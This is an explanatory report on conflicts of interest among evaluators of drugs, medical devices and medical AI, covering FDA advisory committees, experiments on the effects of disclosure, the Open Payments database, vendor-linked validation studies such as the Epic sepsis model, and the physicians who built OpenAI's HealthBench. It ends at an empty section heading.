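The 2015 report measured the quality of members' votes more directly, by comparing them with the FDA's decisions. Members with conflicts were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with the FDA when it approved a drug. The FDA's decision is a poor standard for judging votes, though, because the agency decides after hearing the committee's advice and usually follows it. The institute that published the report also has a possible conflict, since a lawyer for the drug company Pfizer sat on the board that helps choose its research topics and raise its funds.

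The European Medicines Agency is stricter than the FDA. It bars advisers who have current ties to the company whose drug is under review, and it excludes or restricts those with ties from at least the previous three years. It has no rule on payments after the vote. Piller's figures give some support to the view that the FDA could be stricter too. Of the 107 physicians and 11 federal scientists who served on the committees, 47 took less than $800 from drug companies afterwards, so a substantial number had few later ties, but they may not have had the right expertise for every meeting.

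The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let guideline panellists with a relevant tie discuss a treatment recommendation but not vote on it. This keeps the specialist's knowledge available, but it also lets the specialist influence the other members. Kanter and Mankowitz note that the FDA has said a member's main impact is "his or her contribution to the discussion". Suppose a non-voting specialist persuades eleven untied members, raising each one's chance of voting for a drug from 50% to 55%. The chance of a majority then rises from 50% to 63%, a larger increase than the specialist could have achieved with a single vote.

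### The committee that considers AI devices

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee advises on digital technology used in health care and has nine core voting members, according to the FDA's page on the committee. It first met in November 2024 to discuss medical devices that use generative AI. According to the transcript of FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Day 2 Conference* (2024), the agency screened members for interests such as investments, consulting, grants, patents and jobs, and issued no waivers. Some members nevertheless worked closely with industry, including the chief health officer of a start-up and an adviser to digital health start-ups. The industry representative worked for the device maker Medtronic.

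In November 2025 the committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. The transcript of FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) shows that the FDA again issued no waivers. The roster no longer included an industry representative. The Commissioner had announced in April that the FDA would remove industry representatives from its committees where the law allowed.

Guest speakers presented evidence and answered questions but did not deliberate or vote. The FDA asked them to declare their own interests but did not formally screen them. One declared interests in Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and Spring Health, a mental health company. The others reported no relevant interests, including one whom the roster listed as chief medical and scientific officer of Verily, a health technology company.

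The committee didn't judge a particular company's product at either meeting, so a member's link to one start-up mattered less than it would in a vote on that start-up's device. But the committee was advising the FDA on what evidence to require from makers of AI devices, and stricter requirements could raise costs for every company in the field.

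## Disclosure: experiments and the US payments database

Virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah's *The Limits of Transparency*. But people cannot tell from a disclosure how much to correct for a conflict of interest. If the radiologist declares her stock options and reports that the software finds 88 of 100 tumours, the hospital still cannot tell whether the true number is 88, 85 or 70. Disclosure could also change what an expert reports.

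### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both problems in an experiment with 147 students, randomly making each one an adviser or an estimator. Over six rounds, the estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. The advisers knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. They examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each estimator, who then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away before guessing. Cain also described the experiment in a doctoral dissertation of the same title.

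Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were more than $5 off. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so they gained when the estimator was accurate. Advisers in the other two groups earned $1 if the guess was 50 cents to $1 above the true value, rising to $5.50 if it was more than $5 above. Estimators advised by one of these two groups saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion, disclosing that the adviser's pay depended on how high the guess was. Estimators advised by the other group did not learn how their advisers were paid. All advisers also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they advised.

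| Average per round | Same incentives | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

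Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when estimators knew about the conflict. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew. The average gap between suggestion and guess grew from $5.17 to $7.64, but this increase of about $2.50 was smaller than the $4 increase in the suggestions. Estimators therefore made larger errors and earned about a fifth less.

The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant. The changes in earnings fell just short of significance (p = 0.052 for estimators and 0.07 for advisers), and the extra discounting could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The students also tended to undervalue the jars, which were worth $18.16 on average. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but estimators lost money because their individual guesses were further from the true values, some too high and others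 too low.

Cain and colleagues addressed these weaknesses in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict exaggerated by about $31,000 when it was not disclosed and $52,000 when it was. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew of the conflict, but their average earnings per house still fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87. Learning the true price of the previous house before each of the last two rounds did not detectably help them.

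### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Cain and colleagues proposed that disclosure gives advisers a moral licence. Most people feel some guilt about misleading someone who trusts them, and may feel less once they have given a warning. Advisers may also exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. The coin-jar experiment could not separate these motives. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later examined both.

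People who receive biased advice discount it too little, partly because they find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

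An expert who declares a fee from an AI company might likewise feel freer to give its product the benefit of the doubt. But the advisers in these experiments were anonymous, earned more by misleading people, and had no professional reputation to lose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers did have reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

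### Pressure to follow advice one distrusts

When people deal directly with a conflicted adviser, disclosure can reduce their trust in the advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, according to six experiments in *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013). Someone who learns that an adviser will earn a fee if they follow the advice may feel obliged to help the adviser earn it. People may also worry that a refusal will look like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports evidence of this worry from three experiments with medical scenarios and one with real money at stake.

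This pressure is probably weaker for a stranger who reads a published evaluation than for a hospital manager who has to reject a colleague's recommendation in person. But published disclosures can also increase trust, because readers may take a company's interest in the writer as a sign of expertise. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) examined this effect on blogs, where a short, clear notice competes with the rest of the page. A later review, *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), recommended involving an outside party in disclosure and encouraging recipients to deliberate.

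Disclosure may also work better where advisers face feedback, sanctions or strong professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that some experiments support this but doubt that the favourable results apply to medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain's dissertation suggests that disclosure should help people who receive conflicted advice often enough to know how much to discount it, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers.

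The experiments may also exaggerate the benefits of distrust. Sah and Feiler (2020) point out in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* that earlier researchers often combined disclosure with poor advice. If the radiologist with options has reported her results accurately, a hospital that discounts them will make a worse decision.

### What professional readers do with a disclosure

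Physicians and scientists might be expected to handle disclosures better than students do. Two randomised trials tested this and seem to disagree.

In the first experiment, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues wrote summaries of imaginary trials of three invented drugs. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* describes the design. Each trial had high, medium or low rigour. Its summary named no funder, or gave the funder as either the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or a drug company in which the lead author had a financial interest. Across the three drugs, these combinations made 27 summaries. The researchers invited 503 internists, and the 269 who took part each read three summaries, one for each drug.

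The internists correctly distinguished strong trials from weak ones. But they were less likely to rate a trial as highly rigorous when the summary named a company as the funder than when it named no funder (odds ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.87), and they were less willing to prescribe the drug (odds ratio 0.68, 0.49 to 0.94). If half of them would have prescribed a drug when no funder was named, an odds ratio of 0.68 means about 40% would do so when a company was named. The gap between company-funded and NIH-funded trials was larger.

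The second trial, reported in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), used real papers submitted to the Annals of Emergency Medicine over almost four years. Reviewers for this journal normally see neither the authors' names nor their interests. For each paper, the researchers randomly decided whether the first reviewer would receive the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations, then alternated for later reviewers, so they could compare informed and uninformed reviews of the same paper. They obtained 3,041 reviews from 838 reviewers.

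The declarations made no detectable difference to reviewers' scores. On a five-point scale, reviewers who received the declarations gave papers an average of 2.74, and those who didn't gave 2.70 (difference 0.04, 95% confidence interval -0.05 to 0.14). For papers whose authors had declared an interest, the informed reviewers' scores were slightly higher, at 2.96 against 2.85, though chance could explain this. Most informed reviewers remembered seeing the declarations. Reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them.

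Many of these declarations gave reviewers little reason to worry. Of the 525 papers with a declared interest, 140 reported government funding and 115 reported commercial funding. But the scores for the commercially funded papers were also almost the same, at 2.88 and 2.85. The confidence interval for the difference (-0.24 to 0.30) excludes a drop of 0.4 points, which the journal's editors typically gave as the smallest change that would alter their decision.

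The internists in one trial had only short summaries and could compare funders side by side, whereas the reviewers in the other had a full paper to assess. The internists may also have given the answer they thought was expected. Their invitation described a study of prescribing decisions, but according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), they knew the study was about funding disclosure.

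A third trial supports this explanation. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of a real company-funded trial, without revealing what the study was about. Adding the funder and the authors' interests changed the doctors' confidence in the conclusions by -0.4 points on a ten-point scale (-1.3 to 0.4). The team had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so a moderate one remains possible. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a trial in which Dutch psychiatrists judged a fictitious drug study, also found no effect of disclosing funding. Psychiatrists who received company money or visits from sales representatives did find the drug study more credible.

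Even the internists' scepticism was a crude correction, because they marked down company-funded trials however well designed they were. The journal's editor objected that physicians should judge a trial by the information in the full report. The NEJM commentary replied that readers can't see every decision behind a trial. Readers therefore have good reason to be suspicious, but they can't tell from a disclosure which papers deserve suspicion.

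### How Open Payments works

Most disclosure depends on experts reporting their own ties, but the US Open Payments program requires companies to report them. Congress created it in 2010 through the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of the Affordable Care Act. Makers of drugs, medical devices, biological products and medical supplies must report what they give to physicians and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes the reports in a searchable database. Data collection began in August 2013.

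According to *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2012), the reports cover consulting and speaking fees, meals, travel, gifts, royalties, research grants and stock options. The law set the threshold at $10 for a single payment, and smaller payments count once they total more than $100 over the year. As enacted, it allowed fines of up to $150,000 a year for accidental omissions and $1 million for deliberate ones.

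The database separates personal payments from research money. If a device maker pays a radiologist to give a talk, the fee is a "general" payment. If it pays her hospital for a study she leads, the money appears as research funding associated with her name. Shares and other ownership interests have their own category. *Industry payments to physician journal editors* (Wong, Avalos and Callaham, 2019) reports that physicians can dispute an entry but few check their records, and that critics also complain of vague categories and a lack of context.

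Anyone can compare these records with what an expert has declared. Coderre-Ball and Phillips (2024), in *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research*, did so for 56 papers on a surgical implant. They looked up each US physician author's payments in the year of publication and the years before and after. Of the 149 authors who had received more than $100, 121 (81%) had not declared a conflict. The undeclared total was under $1,000 for 54 of them and over $100,000 for 11.

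These authors did not all necessarily break a rule, since some of the payments may have been unrelated to the implant. Authors can look more honest when researchers count only relevant payments. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* identified 116 authors of bowel disease studies who had relevant ties. Of these, 77% had declared all of them and 13% had declared none.

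The records can also show ties that journals do not ask about. Wong and colleagues looked up 333 senior editors at 35 leading medical journals. In an average year, 42% personally received money or other benefits from industry, and 15% received more than $10,000. Many journals required detailed declarations from authors but had no standard way of telling readers about editors' ties.

Coderre-Ball and Phillips note that the database omits payments from outside the United States and payments to PhD researchers who are not physicians. The database would miss many virologists and mathematicians even if AI companies had to report their payments, so a payments register for AI evaluators would need wider coverage.

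### Whether publication changed behaviour

Before the database opened, Norris and colleagues hoped that it would encourage more accurate declarations or discourage physicians from taking company money, but they had no evidence for either effect. About 48% of US physicians still received company payments in 2015, though that figure alone cannot show whether payments would have been more common without the database.

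Most of the evidence on prescribing concerns the payments themselves rather than their publication. MDedge's *Do industry payments increase prescribing for some targeted therapies?* describes a study in which cancer specialists who received general payments had about twice the odds of prescribing certain kidney cancer drugs (odds ratio 2.05, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.14). For leukaemia drugs, the odds ratio was 1.29. The payments may not have caused these differences, and neither figure shows whether publishing them changed prescribing. Aaron Mitchell, an oncologist who studies these payments, suggested in MDedge's *Greater Transparency of Oncologists' Pharma Relationships Needed* (2024) that exposing them may have had a perverse effect on physicians. He was offering an opinion rather than reporting a measurement, though moral licensing could produce such an effect.

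Disclosure could plausibly deter conflicts of interest, but this is unproven. John and colleagues suggest that researchers who expect to disclose a tie may hesitate to accept it, or may word their conclusions more cautiously. In a dissertation, Cain warns that people may instead rearrange their affairs to avoid triggering disclosure requirements, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off.

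Disclosure has been much more successful at helping others detect and study ties than at helping readers correct a biased judgment. Without it, researchers could not have compared the votes of FDA advisers with and without ties, or found the undeclared payments to authors. Readers have benefited less partly because nobody has told them how to make the correction. A peer reviewer who learns of a serious conflict could recommend rejection, examine the methods more closely or consult another expert, and John and colleagues found no consensus on which to do. They suggest that editors could routinely assign an extra reviewer or a methods specialist to such papers.

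## Medical AI products: validation by clinicians with ties to the makers

Hospitals usually have to rely on published studies to judge whether a medical AI product works. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* that makers in Europe must supply clinical evidence to get a product certified, but that this evidence is not public. More than half of the papers they found on radiology products have an author, funder or declared interest linked to the maker.

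### How many studies are independent

Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) made the first count in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, an earlier review by the same group at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. They listed 100 products with the CE mark, which a maker needs before it can sell a medical device in Europe, and searched for peer-reviewed papers on each. They found none for 64 of the products. The other 36 had 237 papers in total, of which 116 (49%) were vendor-independent, meaning that the maker had not helped to write or fund them. About a third of the products were in the lowest risk class, where makers could certify their own devices without an outside audit.

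Antonissen and colleagues repeated the exercise for 173 products from 90 vendors, using a list from March 2023. They found 421 more papers and dropped 19 about discontinued products, which brought the total to 639. Two-thirds of the products now had at least one paper. Of the added papers, 188 (45%) were vendor-independent. The drop from 49% was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 4. The two sets of papers overlap in time, because the second can include older papers on the 88 products that were new to the list.

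Both teams judged independence from each paper's author list, funding statement and disclosures. Anyone can repeat that check, but it misses undisclosed ties, and most paid US authors of pelvic mesh papers left theirs out. It also treats a paper written entirely by the maker's staff like one the maker only partly funded. The search may also have lowered the independent share. The teams found 26% of the first set and 35% of the second by hand, partly on the makers' websites, and a maker is more likely to list a study it took part in.

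Neither review compared the accuracy reported in independent papers with that reported in the others. The percentages therefore measure how common ties are, but not whether those ties change the results.

### What makers pay clinicians

Two 2025 studies used the Open Payments database to measure industry payments. In one of them, *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Bergman, Patel and Shah matched the database to the FDA's list of AI devices and found $59.3 million in non-research payments to 46,315 clinicians from 2017 to 2023. The annual total rose from $5.3 million to $14.5 million over that period.

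Clinicians received an average of about $1,280 each over seven years, but most payments were far smaller. About 97% of the clinicians received food or drink. The median payment was $21 for heart rhythm specialists and $48 for radiologists. The average payments were much higher, at $156 and $517 respectively, because a few large consulting or speaking fees can greatly raise an average.

The second study, a research letter in JAMA by David-Dan Nguyen and colleagues, found about twice as much, with $120.2 million paid to hospitals and 53,137 health professionals over the same years, according to Psychiatric News' *Physician Payments by Companies With AI-Powered Medical Devices Increasing*. Of this, $61.1 million was for general payments such as consulting fees and $59.1 million for research. Bergman and colleagues had left research payments out of their main figure but put them at roughly $60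 million. The two studies' totals are therefore nearly the same when research is included, and differences in how they matched companies and devices to payments could explain the remaining gap.

AuntMinnie's *AI industry paid $39.7M for radiology devices between 2017 and 2023* gives a third figure, $179 million. That figure seems to include the $59.1 million in research money twice. The same article gives the 2023 total as $24.6 million, and even seven years at that level would come to only $172 million.

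Nguyen's team could link only 79 of 846 devices to any payment, and Bergman's only 95 of 390 companies. They disagree about why. Bergman and colleagues argue that companies with FDA-authorised devices have to report, so most of those with no linked payments probably paid nobody. According to Palmer (2025), in *As medical AI use grows, industry payments to providers remain opaque*, Nguyen thinks that a large majority probably had financial relationships they did not have to report. The reporting rules apply most clearly to products that public insurance pays for directly. Hospitals often buy radiology software as part of a larger system, with no separate reimbursement, so its makers may conclude that the rules do not cover them.

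Neither team had the companies' own accounts, so neither could settle the question. A lack of recorded payments is weak evidence that a product's evaluators have no ties. Nguyen began the research after a widely used cancer guideline recommended an AI tool for prostate cancer. He found no payments from its maker in the database, but the tool did not have FDA authorisation at the time, so the maker may not have had to report any. Palmer adds that many hospitals choose AI products through committees that include administrators, and that companies do not have to report payments to administrators.

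The totals also leave out physicians' shares in companies. CMS, the federal agency that runs Open Payments, records those separately. A clinician who founded an AI company could therefore have a much larger stake than anyone in these studies without adding to either total.

Neither study shows that payments bias validation. The researchers did not examine who had tested the products or what the testers had reported, and many of the payments may have been for marketing or training. Kaustav Shah, one of Bergman's co-authors, told Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, that the team did not even know how the relationships had affected use of the devices.

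Hospitals should have less trouble finding a specialist without ties to the maker when they test software that reads scans than when they test a heart-mapping system. Among clinicians who treat patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, about 75% of heart rhythm specialists had received a payment linked to an AI device, compared with 7.6% of diagnostic radiologists. Even if the true figure for radiologists were several times higher, most would have received no such payment.

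### A stroke study with a vendor's co-founder among its authors

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the main arteries of the brain. Doctors can often remove the clot, and patients recover better the sooner they do it, so some hospitals use software to flag likely cases for a radiologist to read first. *Head-to-head comparison of commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (Schlossman, Ro and colleagues, 2022) compared two such programs, iSchemaView's RAPID LVO and Avicenna.AI's CINA LVO, at the University of California, Irvine.

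Peter Chang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Avicenna.AI, and he and another author, Daniel Chow, own shares in it. Both are paid consultants for Canon Medical, which funded the study but, according to the paper, had no part in it. Chow helped gather and analyse the data. The paper lists Chang's work as data analysis and software programming. Jennifer Soun, who declared no shares, designed the study.

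The team ran both programs on the scans of 253 people with suspected strokes. Two neuroradiologists checked the original radiology reports to establish the right answers, and a third settled disagreements. The team separately analysed ten more patients with blockages in a smaller branch, because neither program had FDA approval for detecting such blockages.

| | RAPID LVO | CINA LVO |
|---|---|---|
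| Large vessel occlusions found (of 29) | 26 | 22 |
| False alarms (of 224 patients without one) | 32 | 4 |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 96% |
| Smaller-branch blockages found (of 10) | 8 | 3 |

The paper discloses CINA's weakness. It reports that CINA detected 76% of occlusions, and also gives the 98% reported in an earlier validation study co-written by Chang and Chow. Its abstract states that RAPID was more sensitive, while CINA was more accurate and raised fewer false alarms.

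Some of the choices in the paper still favour CINA, although the team could defend each of them. One is the use of accuracy, which is a poor measure when few patients have the condition. A program that never raised an alarm would have been right for 224 of the 253 patients, or 89%, which is better than RAPID, but would have missed every such stroke. Analysing the smaller blockages separately also helped CINA. If the team had included them in the main results, RAPID would have found 87% of all the blockages and CINA 64%, a gap of 23 percentage points instead of 14. The team did publish the counts that readers need to calculate this.

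The paper does not name the neuroradiologists who decided the correct answers, so a reader cannot tell whether a shareholder was among them. It also does not state whether they had seen what the programs marked, who ran CINA on the scans, or whether Avicenna.AI had used scans from the same hospital to develop it. It gives a version number for RAPID but not for CINA. The study could also have favoured RAPID, the competitor, because it included only patients whose scans already had a RAPID result, and the radiologists who wrote the original reports may have seen that result.

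The authors offered to share their raw data, which would help with some of these questions, but a few sentences in the paper could have answered most of them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, asks authors to describe any steps they took to stop conflicts of interest from influencing the work. The stroke study came out earlier and was not a randomised trial, but the same request would suit it. If people without shares had run the programs, and the neuroradiologists had worked without seeing the output, Chang's stake would have mattered much less.

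### Paige.AI and Memorial Sloan Kettering

Chang's interest was personal, but a hospital can also own part of the company whose product its staff develop and test. Paige.AI, which makes software for detecting cancer in images of tissue, launched in February 2018 with $25 million in venture capital. It had an exclusive agreement to use the archive of 25 million tissue slides at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

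In September 2018, ProPublica and The New York Times reported that three hospital insiders had founded the company. The head of the pathology department, the head of a research laboratory and a member of the hospital's executive board all held equity, as did the hospital itself. Three other board members had invested. Many of the hospital's pathologists objected that it was unfair for a few colleagues to profit from diagnoses the whole department had made over decades. They also questioned the commercial use of patients' slides without the patients' knowledge, even with names removed.

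The dispute was about ownership and data, and the reports contained no allegations that anyone had falsified a test. But the arrangement made independent validation harder. Even a pathologist with no shares in Paige.AI worked for a hospital that had them, and might have had to report an unwelcome result to a department head with a stake in the company. Outside researchers could not easily repeat the work on the same slides, because the company had exclusive rights to them. Thomas Fuchs, the laboratory head who co-founded Paige.AI, was also the senior author of a 2019 Nature Medicine paper that tested cancer-detection software on 44,732 slides and disclosed his role in the company.

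The department head, David Klimstra, said he would give up his stake. In January 2019 the hospital barred its top executives from sitting on the boards of drug and healthcare companies. It also made permanent its limits on how executives and leading researchers could profit from work done there. Paige.AI was only one reason for these changes. The hospital's chief medical officer, José Baselga, had resigned a week before the Paige.AI story appeared, after reporters found that he had not disclosed millions of dollars in company payments in his research papers.

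Unlike the declaration in the stroke paper, these safeguards are structural, but they mainly affect senior leaders. The hospital could still hold equity in a company whose product its own pathologists evaluated. Sending the slides or the software to another hospital for evaluation would address that conflict, which no individual's recusal can do.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known outside test of a medical AI product involved a model that hundreds of US hospitals already used. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had built it to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who does not. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect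 model would have an AUC of 1.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), they reported an AUC of 0.63. At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 of the 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and would have received no warning for two-thirds of the patients who developed it.

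Epic objected that the Michigan team had not tuned the model, as a hospital should before using it. Changing the alert threshold would have changed the number of alerts but not the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have raised the AUC. The two sides also defined the start of sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

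A later Michigan study, published in NEJM AI in 2024, suggests another explanation. The original model had an AUC of 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to about chance level when they also excluded those made after doctors had begun to suspect it. The model apparently relied on signs that doctors were already worried, such as orders for tests or antibiotics. A developer could therefore honestly report a high score that misled hospitals about how useful the warnings would be.

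AI products often do worse in a new setting no matter who tests them, so the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's does not measure bias. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a review, found that the software was slightly less accurate on data from outside the setting where its developers had trained it. Both stroke programs also detected a smaller share of occlusions at Irvine than in their earlier validation studies, although only one of those studies had shareholders among its authors.

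In 2021 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had offered some hospitals as much as $1 million for adopting practices it recommended, including the use of its algorithms. Such payments could have discouraged hospitals from examining closely whether the algorithms worked. The Michigan researchers could test the model without Epic's help because it was already scoring their hospital's patients, whereas evaluators of an unreleased chatbot need its maker's cooperation.

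In October 2022, STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The outside test probably contributed to these changes, but it came only after hundreds of hospitals had started using the original model.

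### Whether tied evaluators report better results

Few researchers have directly compared evaluations of medical AI with and without ties to the makers, and their results do not show a consistent bias. Husarek, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, combined studies of software that looks for fractures on ordinary X-rays. In the four industry-funded studies that tested the software on its own, it found 94% of fractures (95% confidence interval 89% to 97%), compared with 89% (82% to 94%) in the 11 other studies. But it correctly cleared 86% of patients without fractures in the funded studies, compared with 90% in the others.

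If 250 of 1,000 patients had a fracture, the figures from the funded studies would mean about 12 more fractures found and 30 more false alarms. Missing fewer fractures but raising more false alarms is not clearly a better result. The team did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, and the confidence intervals overlap.

The type of scan that researchers used to establish the right answers may also explain part of the gap. All the industry-funded studies relied on X-rays, which can miss small fractures. Two of the studies without industry funding used CT scans, which show more detail, or reports based on them. The software found only 42% and 72% of fractures in those two studies, which lowered the group's average. But a company that prefers a flattering result has a reason to choose the easier comparison, so funding could affect the results through the choice of scan.

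*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) combined 48 randomised trials of software that points out growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. The trials measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Across all the trials, 10 of the 16 systems significantly improved detection. The team then excluded 29 trials in which an author had a tie to a maker of such systems, including research funding, speaking fees or the free loan of equipment. In the remaining trials, only two systems, CADEYE and GI Genius, still showed a significant benefit.

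Removing 60% of the trials would make many results non-significant even if the ties had no effect, so the loss of significance is weak evidence of bias. It is better to compare the size of the benefit, which can be roughly calculated from the review's list of trials. In the 29 trials with ties, doctors found an adenoma in 46.1% of patients with the software and 39.9% without it, a gain of about 6 percentage points. In the 19 trials without ties, the figures were 43.8% and 36.2%, a gain of nearly 8 points. The trials with ties therefore did not report a larger benefit. The calculation ignores differences between the products and patients, so it cannot rule out a modest bias in either direction.

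The design of these trials may have limited the influence of ties. Each one compared patients examined with and without the software at the same hospitals, so an investigator could not make the product look better only by choosing easy cases. Investigators who test software on a collection of old scans have more freedom to choose cases. One author of the review works in a department endowed by Fujifilm, the maker of CADEYE, and the review discloses this conflict.

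A tie might instead affect how authors describe their results. Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, looked for spin in 423 medical AI studies published in 2023. In 56%, the abstract's conclusions focused selectively on significant results. In 24%, the authors recommended the product for clinical practice without testing it on outside data in the same study. Strong wording such as "clearly shows" was the broadest sign of spin and appeared in 71%, but it is not misleading if the results justify it.

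Yuan and Tan recorded each study's funding and competing interests, but they did not report whether either was associated with spin. Elsewhere in medicine, *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* combined seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found that spin was about as common in industry-funded studies as in others (risk ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.34). Researchers could test whether medical AI is different by removing the names and disclosures from a set of papers and asking clinicians to rate how far the conclusions go beyond the results.

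## OpenAI's physicians: HealthBench and the Penda Health study

OpenAI has its own network of physicians who judge how well its models handle health questions. By June 2026 the network had more than 260 members in 60 countries, who had reviewed over 700,000 sample responses, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Physicians OpenAI selected wrote the scoring criteria for its HealthBench benchmark and graded patient records in a study of an AI assistant at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The network's feedback also helps OpenAI improve its models, so the physicians in it are closer to consultants than to outside testers.

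### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations. Each ends with a message from a member of the public or a health professional, and the model being tested writes the reply. The 262 physicians who worked on it came from 26 specialties, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. They wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the replies, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which describes a later benchmark.

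*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), the paper on the Penda study, describes a multi-step process OpenAI used to select physicians for quality and performance. Its account of the panel does not include rates of pay, so readers cannot tell how much income a physician would lose if OpenAI stopped offering them work.

Each criterion is worth between -10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides which criteria a reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available, and a negative result counts as zero.

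In one HealthBench conversation, a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia, a disorder that prevents normal clotting. The patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment, and their blood pressure is falling. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, list four criteria. A reply earns 10 points for telling the clinician in the first one or two sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids to restore blood pressure, and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it never tells the clinician to call for emergency help. Three replies that all mention fluids but give no dose would score very differently:

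| When the reply tells the clinician to call for help | Points out of 25 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| In the first two sentences | 17 | 68% |
| Later | 7 | 28% |
| Never | -3 | 0% |

If the criteria had not included the dose, the first reply would have scored 100%. If calling for help had been worth 5 points in each direction instead of 10, the last reply would have scored 10%. A physician with a tie to the company could defend any of these choices.

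*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for weighting one element above another. Medical guidelines can't settle how many points a criterion deserves, but they can be used to check its content, which seems mostly sound. *Position* (2026), an outside analysis, compared the 985 clinical criteria in a later version, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines and found that the guidelines supported 89% of the criteria and contradicted 28 of them, or about 3%.

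Clinicians who evaluate AI models can recuse themselves when they have a conflict of interest. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), 14 clinicians from Chinese hospitals declared any interests in the models under test, and those with a direct conflict took no part in the final decision on the criteria concerned. Recusal would not work for HealthBench, because all its physicians worked with OpenAI.

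### Whether the grader agrees with physicians

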